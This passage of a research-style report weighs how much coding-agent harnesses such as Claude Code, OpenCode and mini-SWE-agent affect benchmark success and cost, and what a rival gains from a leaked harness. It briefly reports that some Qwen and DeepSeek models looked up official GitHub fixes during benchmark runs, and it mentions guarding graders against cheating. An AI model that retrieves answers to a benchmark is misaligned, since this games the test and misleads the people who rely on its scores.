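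All the components together raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.37 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.21. Both gains are smaller than the combined gains from the two best components when each was added alone. The full version also included the two components that had lowered scores on their own. A version without those two might have scored higher, but it was not tested. The table compares the full NanoHarness with two products.

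| Model | mini-SWE-agent | NanoHarness | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88 | 50.25 | 51.68 | 52.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.14 | 51.35 | 52.48 | 52.76 |

NanoHarness achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that Claude Code brought over mini-SWE-agent, partly because its three specialised subagents do exactly the work that ProgramBench requires. OpenCode, which was not built for the benchmark, came within 0.65 points of Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max and 0.28 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. They are the numerator of the formula for a follower that already uses OpenCode, which anyone can download.

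The share of the gap closed can mislead when two models are this close. Suppose Qwen3.7-Max is the follower and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code is the leader. Moving the follower from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code closes 9.45 of the 9.88 points between them, or 96 percent. Moving it from OpenCode to Claude Code closes 60 percent, but the gap is only 1.08 points to begin with.

In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program and learns what the original does by running it with different inputs. With mini-SWE-agent, the agent used up its budget on these runs in some recorded attempts and hardly ran the original in others. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran the original 133 times with mini-SWE-agent and passed 25 percent of the tests. With NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68 percent. For the calendar program calcurse, the number of runs rose from 3 with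 mini-SWE-agent to 45 with NanoHarness, and the share of tests passed rose from 62 to 75 percent. A competitor could learn to avoid both extremes from a published paper as easily as from another company's source code.

### When the context window is short

Compression lowered scores on ProgramBench, but it was essential in the medical tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, where the conversations outgrew the models' context windows. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They built a harness with interchangeable parts and used it to run Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters.

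Fan and colleagues compared four methods of keeping the conversation short with doing nothing to shorten it. Without context management, an attempt failed as soon as the conversation exceeded the context window, which happened in 78.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified attempts with a 32,000-token window and 8.7 percent with a 128,000-token window. Averaged over models and methods, the gain from shortening the conversation was 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8 as the window grew.

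The table below applies the formula to two of the Nemotron models on SWE-bench Verified. The follower is the 120-billion-parameter model, which starts without context management. The leader is the 550-billion-parameter model, whose harness uses the most elaborate of the four methods.

| Context window | Follower before | Follower in leader's harness | Leader | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
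| 32,000 tokens | 11.4 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 70 |
| 128,000 tokens | 40.2 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 15 |

It is unrealistic to assume that a follower in 2026 has no context management, and a crude version works nearly as well as an elaborate one. The simplest method replaces the text of old tool outputs with a short note. With the shortest context window, it raised the four models' average on SWE-bench Verified from 10 to 45 percent. The most elaborate method, which also stores the discarded text for later retrieval and has the model write summaries, reached 46 percent. Models almost never retrieved the stored text. If the 120-billion-parameter model had started with the simple method, it would already have scored 43.0 percent with the shortest window and gained nothing from the leader's version. Much of the Claude Code source that attracted attention after the leak deals with compression, and these results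 suggest that having some form of compression matters far more for the resolve rate than having Anthropic's.

Fan and colleagues also removed the planning tool and, separately, replaced the file and search tools with a bare command line. Both changes hurt the smallest model badly. Planning raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6 to 25.2 percent, mostly because it kept the model working long enough to attempt a repair. Planning barely changed the accuracy of the two strongest models. The file and search tools added 15.0 points to the smallest Nemotron model's score, but the largest scored 3.6 points higher without them.

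In this case, copying the leader's best harness would have hurt the follower. The 550-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 percent with only a command line. The same design would have lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 25.2 percent to 10.2 percent. Fan and colleagues traced similar failures on Terminal-Bench to the small model calling tools that it had learned to use in training but that the harness didn't offer. Two-thirds of its attempts ended that way.

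However, a model's general ability doesn't fully explain how much it benefits from a harness. With the full harness, Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored slightly higher than the largest Nemotron model on SWE-bench Verified, but its score fell 23.2 points when it had only the command line. Without dedicated tools, a third of its attempts ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line, the same change raised its score by 6.7 points. A follower therefore can't tell from its model's general ability alone how much of a leader's design to copy.

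### Beyond programming

Some of the largest gains from switching between established harnesses are on scientific work. *DeltaScience* (2026) tests agents on 65 research problems, such as designing molecules or reconstructing the plasma boundary in a fusion reactor, with time limits of 1 to 48 hours. The model HY4 scored 27.3 out of 100 with the harness CodeBuddy and 38.3 with another harness, DSH. It attempted each task five times with each harness, and the 95 percent interval for the 11.0-point gain runs from 6.7 to 15.4, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

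The best agent on this benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, scored 61.3. Switching HY4 to DSH closed 11.0 of the 34.0 points between it and that agent, or 32 percent. The comparison did not include HY4 in Codex, so it shows what a follower can gain from a better harness in general, rather than from access to OpenAI's. Timeouts, which count as zero, may explain part of the difference. On the fusion problem, HY4 in CodeBuddy earned full marks three times and 64.2 once, but one timeout lowered its average to 72.8.

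*InfoOrgBench* (2026), by contrast, found that the model mattered much more than the harness when agents organised scattered information into a hierarchy. The models' average scores span 27.2 points, while the harnesses' average effects range only from −0.7 to +0.6. Changing the harness moved the score by at most 2.3 points for seven of the nine models, and by 5.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which varied the most. A competitor whose model scores near the bottom could close only a small part of its gap to the top by changing harness.

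*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates average gaps across many benchmarks, adjusting for differences in difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.451 between the best and worst models and 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. Switching from the worst harness to the best would therefore close about 19 percent of the gap between the worst model and the best. This figure assumes that a harness helps every model equally, which the results for the Nemotron models contradict, and few competitors would start from the worst harness. However, a better harness would close a larger percentage of the gap between models of similar strength.

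### An Olympiad medal from a public model

The strongest case for catching up with a harness alone comes from mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ByteDance announced strong results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, solved five of the six with models that anyone could use. Their software is much simpler than a coding harness. It consists of prompts and a loop in which the model checks and corrects its own proofs, without tools or web search.

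The model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. The same model, given a different prompt, then acts as a strict examiner. It checks the proof step by step and lists the problems, separating errors from steps that lack a full justification. An optional check removes mistaken complaints. The model then revises the proof and examines it again. The software accepts a proof only after it has passed five examinations, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults. The whole procedure runs several times because many first attempts fail.

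Three models of different strengths reached the same result when run in the same loop. The baseline scores come from MathArena, an independent project that had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best one for human graders to score.

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the verification loop |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 21.4 percent | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6 percent | 5 of 6 problems |
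| GPT-5 | 38.1 percent | 5 of 6 problems |

If the leader has GPT-5 with the loop and the follower has Grok-4 without it, giving the follower the loop closes the entire gap. A six-problem exam is too short to show small differences between models, and all three may have reached the same limit. Still, these improvements are much larger than the usual differences between coding harnesses.

Extra computing power can't account for all of the gain, because the baseline, which writes 32 solutions and chooses the best, also uses a lot of it. But the baseline has no way to use the faults in one solution to improve the next. The loop also helped because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens to think before each answer, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each further step let it use up to 32,768 more. A model that can reason for longer before answering would presumably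 need the loop less.

MathArena also tested the loop on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7 percent by itself, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human participants. With the loop it scored 94.5 percent and would have come third. Huang and Yang published their code before the contest, so they could not have adjusted it to the problems.

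The next generation of models did not immediately make the loop unnecessary. GPT-5, which came out after the Olympiad, scored 38.1 percent without the loop. That was only 6.5 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much smaller gain than the loop gave. But developers can train a model to do the checking itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which cites Huang and Yang, pursues mathematical reasoning that a model can verify for itself. Once a leader has trained its model to do this, it no longer depends on the loop, though a follower can still run the loop around its own model.

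## Does a better harness raise success rates, or mainly cut costs?

For bug repair, switching between good harnesses usually changes the cost much more than the success rate. The leading lab's harness can be the more expensive one. With the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code has cost two to three times as much as harnesses that solved about as many tasks.

### Switching harnesses or running the same one twice

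An agent's score varies from run to run, even with the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?*, an October 2026 study from Shandong University, compared the differences between harnesses with this variation. The researchers ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They separated the 45 hardest tasks, which would take a human engineer more than an hour, from 447 others. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the rest. The agents had no internet access, because in earlier runs the Qwen and DeepSeek models had looked up the official fix on GitHub in 71 percent of attempts.

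On the hard tasks, a second run in the same harness typically flipped 13 percent of results between pass and fail. Switching harnesses also flipped 13 percent, while switching models flipped 26 percent. Each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. The table shows the percentage of tasks in the larger set that each agent resolved, averaged over repeated runs. The row for Claude Opus 5.5 covers only the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

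| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by only 0.2 points on average across the four models (90 percent interval: −0.9 to +1.2). Claude Code's 2-point lead with Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.

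The clearest exception is OpenCode's low score with Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode limits each reply to 32,000 tokens and doesn't prompt the model to continue when it hits the limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. In a small, direct test of copying one mechanism from a leading harness, the researchers gave OpenCode the exact wording of Claude Code's continuation prompt and reran 41 of the failed tasks. The success rate was 58.5 percent without the added prompt and 63.4 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

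### A year-old release of Claude Code

In the same study, researchers ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks using Claude Code 1.0.100, released on 1 September 2025, and a version about a year newer. It solved 34 tasks with the old version, and 36, 35 and 35 in three runs with the new one. The version that leaked in March 2026 dates from between the two. If a year of Anthropic's engineering adds only a task or two, a competitor gains little on this kind of work from having the March code instead of an older design.

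But 45 tasks are too few to detect a moderate improvement. Two runs typically give different results on about six of them, and only those six can show which harness is better. A true difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. A very large gain is therefore unlikely, but the newer release could be 5 or even 10 points better without the test detecting it. Bug repair also makes little use of features such as long-term memory. A weaker model than Opus 5 might depend more on the newer harness.

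The old release cost $0.73 per task, compared with $1.51 to $1.83 for the new one. The old release doesn't switch on extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so Opus 5 produced about a quarter as much output with it. Because the harness and the amount of thinking both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects on cost or success, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic made the harness less efficient.

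Opus 5 also performed well when the researchers removed tools from the new release. It solved 36 and 37 tasks without the file-editing tools, and 34 without the command line.

### What a solved task costs

Failed attempts use tokens too, so the most useful measure divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate:

cost per solved task = (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) ÷ success rate

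Cached input is text that the server processed in an earlier round. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts its price at 10 percent of the normal input price. In the invented example below, a million tokens cost $3 as new input, $0.30 as cached input and $15 as output. Each attempt produces 20,000 tokens of output.

| Harness | Input tokens | Share cached | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per solved task |
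|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 million | 95% | $1.17 | 50% | $2.34 |
| Higher success rate | 2 million | 95% | $1.17 | 55% | $2.13 |
| Half the input | 1 million | 95% | $0.74 | 50% | $1.47 |
| Faulty caching | 2 million | 30% | $4.68 | 50% | $9.36 |

In the first row, 100,000 tokens of new input cost $0.30, 1.9 million cached tokens cost $0.57 and the output costs $0.30, for a total of $1.17. Raising the success rate by 5 percentage points cuts the cost per solved task by 9 percent, while halving the input cuts it by 37 percent. Faulty caching quadruples the cost per solved task.

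The last row resembles a real fault. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a test by the Belgian research centre imec, one release of Claude Code reused only 30 percent of its input, compared with 97 percent after a fix. A changing item near the start of the prompt, such as the date, is enough to cause this. Codex once had the same problem because its tools were listed in an inconsistent order. Without leaked code, a competitor can still follow the rules Anthropic publishes for avoiding this, which are to put fixed text first, add updates at the end of the conversation, and not change the tools or the model partway through.

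Context compression makes each later round cheaper, but Daniel Vaughan (2026) warns that rewriting earlier text also breaks the cache. Suppose a harness shortens a fully cached prompt from 100,000 tokens to 60,000, and the server has to process the whole shortened prompt as new input. The next round then costs as much as 60,000 new tokens. With the original prompt, it would have cost as much as 10,000, because cached tokens are billed at the 10 percent rate. Each round after that saves the equivalent of 4,000 new tokens, so recovering the extra 50,000 takes 13 rounds.

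Agents that get stuck are another large expense. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent used an average of 698,000 tokens on tasks it failed and 259,000 on those it solved. The agent solved 30.5 percent of the tasks, so about 86 percent of its tokens went to failures. In imec's tests, one or two agents running in Pi repeatedly got into a "doom loop" and produced the same text until the four-hour limit. A harness that stops hopeless attempts early can save a lot of money without raising the success rate.

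### How much costs differ

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The paper was written for a workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
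|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while success rates with the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. Vats and Golev attribute part of the difference in token use to rounds in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode averaged about two such rounds per task, and Goose averaged at most about 0.3.

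The figure of 40 is probably too high. Goose reports only total tokens, not input and output separately. Its total averages 500 to 750 tokens per round over 18 to 25 rounds per task, which is too few for a harness that resends its instructions and the whole conversation each round. Goose may have left some of the repeated input out of its count. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens in the same way, and their counts differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax. Token totals also exaggerate differences in price when most of the input is cached.

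imec avoided these accounting problems by measuring how long it had to rent the chips. It ran Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with two open-weight models on its own servers. The harnesses resolved between 28 and 33 tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, the whole set cost between $9 and just over $10 in every harness. With GLM-5.3-Flash it cost $22.80 in Codex and $45 in both Claude Code and Pi, or $0.69 and $1.41 per resolved task. (The $0.35 and $0.70 in imec's own summary are the costs per attempted task.) The figures for Pi leave out the runs with doom loops.

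In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, GLM-5.3-Flash was also expensive in Claude Code, costing 4.28 yuan per solved task compared with 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in every round, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its shorter prompt, because the model took 141 steps to finish, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

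With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses cost between $0.39 and $0.42 per attempt, so Claude Code's long prompt adds little cost with the models Anthropic built it for. A competitor that ran the copied code with a model like GLM-5.3-Flash could pay more without solving more tasks unless it also trimmed the harness.

### Parts that newer models no longer need

One explanation for the small differences in success is that models can now do what harnesses used to do for them. Anthropic's engineers have described removing several parts of their harnesses for this reason. They had added full context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when its context window was nearly full. Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* calls the resets that remained "just overhead". Anthropic's harness for building whole applications had also divided the work into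 short stages with one feature each. With Opus 4.6, the agent could write code coherently for more than two hours without these stages.

The largest cut came in July 2026, when Anthropic removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic reports no measured loss on its coding evaluations but doesn't give the scores. Its engineers replaced a rule against writing comments in code, for example, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. They moved the instructions for code review and verification into skills, so not all of the removed text had become unnecessary.

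This happened less than four months after the leak. Much of the prompt text that competitors could read in March was probably obsolete for Anthropic's best models by July, though a competitor with a weaker model might still benefit from it.

In *SHarP* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, removing redundant parts from four harnesses cut each one's token costs by at least 10 percent, with similar performance. Two of the harnesses did better without those parts.

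Other parts have lasted longer. Anthropic kept an agent that plans the application and another that tests it. Without the planner, Opus 4.6 built a less ambitious application, while the tester helped only with work at the edge of the model's ability. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, which tend to become unnecessary, from parts that divide work between agents or limit what each one sees, which may not. Anthropic's engineers expect the useful designs to change with each model, not to run out. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the coding company Cursor spends weeks adapting its harness to each new model.

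### Thirty-five releases with one model

A model with fixed weights can't learn to do what its harness does, so harness updates should still help it if they add useful functions. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested this with Alibaba's Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Next-80B in 35 successive releases on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per release.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant upward trend in the share of tasks the agent resolved, which ranged from 23 to 39 percent across releases and peaked in one of the earliest. Token use rose by more than 70 percent, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. The starting prompt grew by 8 percent, and the agent took 18 percent more rounds, each of which resent a longer conversation. One release used 52 percent more tokens than the previous day's version and resolved the same share of tasks. It passed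 all the project's automatic checks, which didn't measure token use.

This fits the view that much harness engineering does little for success rates, but it doesn't show that the model could already do what the updates were meant to help with. Many updates may not have been meant to fix more bugs. One large release added support for other languages in the interface. Later releases also took more rounds, so the ten-minute limit per task may have lowered their success rates. To test whether newer models benefit less from harness improvements, researchers would need to run both an old and a new model with the same series of releases.

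Harness changes can still raise scores when engineers, or software, tailor them to particular tasks. *HarnessX* (2026) reports an average gain of 14.5 points from automatic tuning across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains ranged from almost nothing, where the agent already scored near the maximum, to 44 points for the weakest agent. In *Harness^2*, tuning raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average on a set of programming, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Without its written skills, which are instructions for particular kinds of work, the tuned harness scored 75.5, so most of the gain depended on them. Ordinary product updates have to suit every user and can't target one benchmark.

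### When lower cost becomes capability

A harness that uses fewer tokens can solve more tasks when the token budget is fixed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resolved almost exactly the same share of the larger task set in all three harnesses when there was no token limit. The researchers then recounted the results, counting every attempt that produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The resolve rate fell to 53.5 percent in Claude Code, 49.2 percent in OpenCode and 33.7 percent in mini-SWE-agent. They did not rerun the agents under the limit, and an agent that knew about it might have used fewer tokens.

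The money saved can also pay for a second attempt, but agents often fail the same tasks again. Two runs on the hard tasks had different outcomes on 13 percent of them, and in about half of those cases the second run would be the successful one. A second attempt would therefore add 6 or 7 percentage points to the success rate, and only if the agent could tell which of its two solutions was right. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, a second one would add 25 points.

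Longer runs help only models that can make use of the extra work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic tested each of three models with different budgets for continuing after context compression. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 percent at every budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent. Giving a model less text to read can also improve results. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3 to 61.6 percent when it could filter the output of its tools before reading it.

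A better harness sometimes costs more to run. Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games, once as a single agent and once in a harness with a planner and a tester. The harness run cost over 20 times as much, but its game was playable, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. One engineer judged this single example, and the task was far larger than a typical bug repair.

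A company that runs its own chips can also serve more customers when each task costs less. On the same four chips, imec's agents running GLM-5.3-Flash resolved 26 tasks an hour in Codex and about 13 in Claude Code. A competitor short of computing power could nearly double its output with that model by choosing Codex over Claude Code, and Codex's source code is already public.

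## How fast can rivals build an equivalent harness without the code?

Working from public descriptions alone, developers have built open versions of closed agents within days or weeks. Their speed limits what a leaked or published harness is worth, because a competitor gains only what the code saves over the next-best way of getting a similar one:

time saved = time to reach the same quality without the code − time to adapt the released code

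If a team would need ten weeks to write an equivalent harness but only four to adapt the leader's code to its own model, the release saves it six weeks. If the team could instead adapt an open-source harness in five weeks with equally good results, the release saves only one. When no alternative reaches the same quality, the release also gives the team a better harness, and that benefit is much harder to measure than the time saved.

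### Three closed agents and their open counterparts

The cases with the clearest dates are from 2024 and 2025. They predate current models, which are far better at writing software and need less help from a harness. Cognition's Devin was a programming agent. OpenAI's Deep Research searched the web and wrote reports. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and kept the versions that scored best.

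| Closed agent | Open counterpart | Delay | Closed agent's result | Open counterpart's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin (March 2024) | SWE-agent | weeks | 13.86% on SWE-bench | 12.29% |
| Deep Research (February 2025) | Open Deep Research | about a day | 67.36% on GAIA | 55.15% |
| AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | OpenEvolve | under three weeks | 2.635 on circle packing | 2.634 |

Cognition revealed little about Devin's architecture or the models it used, according to The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming*. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 problems (13.9 percent) sampled from SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. The best earlier system had solved 1.96 percent without being told which files to edit. Princeton's open-source SWE-agent then solved 12.29 percent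 of the full test set, according to The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI*. The 1.6-point gap between Devin and SWE-agent could be chance, since Devin was tested on a sample of only 570 problems.

The delay is weaker evidence of how fast rivals can copy a harness than it seems. The Princeton researchers had also created SWE-bench, and they had probably started on SWE-agent before Devin appeared, so Devin may simply have had a short lead over their work. OpenHands, which began in 2024 under the name OpenDevin, was a more direct attempt to reproduce Devin.

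Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes how a team gave itself 24 hours to reproduce OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI had disclosed little about the harness, so the team took a text-only web browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, an open harness from Microsoft. Magentic-One had scored about 46 percent on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of research. The team reached 55 percent, and most of the improvement came from letting the model write its actions as program code. The same set-up scored 33 percent when the model had to write them in JSON, a rigid data format.

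The remaining 12 points can't all be due to the harness. Hugging Face's agent ran on OpenAI's o1, while OpenAI used o3, which it had trained specifically for web tasks, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that model in Hugging Face's harness to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

Google DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve's code closed but published a paper on how it worked. *OpenEvolve* (2025) followed the same design and nearly equalled the paper's result on one problem, packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. OpenEvolve's sum rose from about 1.87 on the first attempt to 2.32 in the hundredth generation, then to 2.634 after the developer changed the instructions to suggest optimisation techniques. But the best human result was also 2.634, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical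 Optimization on Circle Packing Square n=26*, so OpenEvolve had not reproduced the small improvement that made AlphaEvolve's packing new.

Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, a later open system from September 2025, found a new best packing after trying only 150 programs. A month later, *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. On two of the five, it needed only a small open-weight model, at about a tenth of the cost of leading closed ones. It remained well behind on a group of problems called autocorrelation inequalities. The first working copy thus took less than three weeks, and after five months open systems were ahead of AlphaEvolve on some problems and behind on others.

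### How similar harnesses have become

A team that starts in 2026 has less to guess because the main harnesses share much of their design. Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven harnesses in their study use a control loop that their developers wrote themselves instead of a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain. All the programming harnesses find code by searching for text and file names, not by using embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that many other AI products use for search. Nine of the eleven support skills, nine have hooks, and eight support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect outside tools.

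The harnesses differ more in safety and in how the model edits files. Codex has its own sandbox for three operating systems, while Hermes and OpenCode have no comparable isolation. Aider offers thirteen formats for writing an edit. OpenCode gives OpenAI's models a patch format and has other models replace one piece of text with another. Many of these decisions depend on a developer's own users and models, so a competitor would have to make them again even with the leader's code.

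Features also spread quickly. Between April and July 2026, OpenHands adopted Claude Code's way of calling subagents and its division of the prompt into a fixed part and a changing part. OpenCode looks for skills in the folder where Claude Code keeps them. Comments in Hermes's source credit OpenCode for a method of matching edits and Codex for its approval system. A planning mode in which the agent can study a project but not change it spread from two of the four harnesses made by model developers to all four.

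Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the half-life of a distinctive feature is "currently measurable in weeks". This is their impression from one three-month comparison, not a calculated rate. The comparison began just after the Claude Code leak, so some developers may have had access to the source. They could plausibly have copied the divided prompt from the leaked code, which contained it. However, Claude Code's requests to a server also mark which text to cache, so anyone running a gateway could have seen the division without the source.

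A company may not need to build its own harness. Anthropic offers Claude Code's tools and loop as a software library, and OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably. Databricks' Omnigent coordinates other companies' harnesses and has no code-editing loop of its own. It still has about 312,000 lines of Python, partly because Databricks wrote its own sandbox and permission rules. Using another company's harness saves work on the loop, but makes the company dependent on products that its rivals can change or withdraw.

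### Having a model design the harness

The automatic tuning described earlier, in which an AI model edits a harness's prompts, tools and control code, can also build a harness almost from scratch. Some open systems inspired by AlphaEvolve can do this too. One of them, *ShinkaEvolve*, has designed harnesses for contest mathematics, according to its research paper.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) started from a harness with only a command line. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent, running the same model, read the trajectories and reported why each task succeeded or failed. A third agent edited the harness and recorded which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. After the next round, the software checked these predictions against the results and reversed edits that had not worked. The editing agent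 could not change the model, its reasoning budget or the grader, which ruled out the easiest ways to cheat.

Ten rounds of automatic design took about 32 hours and, with the model fixed, raised the success rate from 69.7 percent with a bare command line to 77.0 percent, a gain of six or seven tasks. In the same comparison, OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9 percent, about two tasks more than the bare command line. A competitor without any of OpenAI's harness code would therefore have nearly matched Codex before the automatic design began. Engineers can also make gains of this size by hand. Zhang and colleagues list a redesign of prompts, control code and checks that raised a fixed model's score from 52.8 to 66.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

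The automatic process started with a few skills that another agent had drawn from public material on coding agents. The gains depended on the benchmark. With models from three other families, the finished harness added 5.1 to 10.1 points on the same Terminal-Bench tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it added only 0.4 points for GPT-5.4, though it used 12 percent fewer tokens.

### Do the improvements carry over to new tasks?

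Lin and colleagues improved the harness on the same 89 tasks they used to score it, so the changes could have helped on those tasks without making the harness better in general. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same method but without the borrowed skills. It used 45 tasks from a corrected version of the benchmark to improve the harness, 10 to choose the best version, and the remaining 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the changes to the harness.

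Repeated attempts also worked better than harness design on the same budget. When a model tried each task five times and picked its own best answer, the average success rate rose from 68.2 to 72.3 percent. Five rounds of harness design lowered it to 67.4 percent. The test used fewer rounds and fewer attempts than Lin and colleagues did, and its 34 tasks were too few to detect a small improvement. Still, a competitor that gains 7 points on a benchmark should not count on the same gain on its customers' work.

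Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the terminal tasks these models can solve, so the harness adds little. They found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They started with a specialised game-playing harness and let the agent write its own notes, skills and tools as it played, such as a tool that compared successive images of the game. With the same number of moves, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Each harness only had to suit a single game, so the result doesn't show whether the agents could have written a good general-purpose product.

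### Which model does the designing

A competitor's speed at automatic design depends mainly on the model it uses as the designer. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, had five models improve small agents for document questions, web-style research, command-line work and general assistance. Each designer worked through three coding harnesses, including its developer's own, and repeated every combination three times, for 180 runs. They measured what fraction of the possible improvement each designer achieved on tasks it had not seen:

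gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

The model designing the harness affected the results more than the coding harness it worked in. On average, Claude Opus 5 achieved 44 percent of the possible improvement and GPT-5.6 Terra 17 percent. The averages by coding harness were 33 percent for mini-SWE-agent, 30 percent for the developers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and 28 percent for OpenCode. Models did better in their developer's own harness than in OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and better than in mini-SWE-agent in only 6 of 20. Claude Code or Codex would therefore not give a competitor a reliable advantage in designing its next harness. The competitor would not need a closed model either, because the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 33 percent, second only to Opus 5.

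An existing harness was sometimes still the better choice. The table compares success rates, in percent, for the best designer on each task, calculated from its average gain, and for the best of five ready-made open harnesses.

| Task | Before | Best automatic design | Best ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (documents) | 34 | 78 | 73 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 46 | 76 | 70 |
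| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 24 | 45 | 61 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0 | 45 | 51 |

Automatically designed harnesses beat downloadable ones on the two tasks that require finding information in a fixed collection of documents. On the other two tasks, a team would have gotten better results by downloading a harness, which takes minutes.

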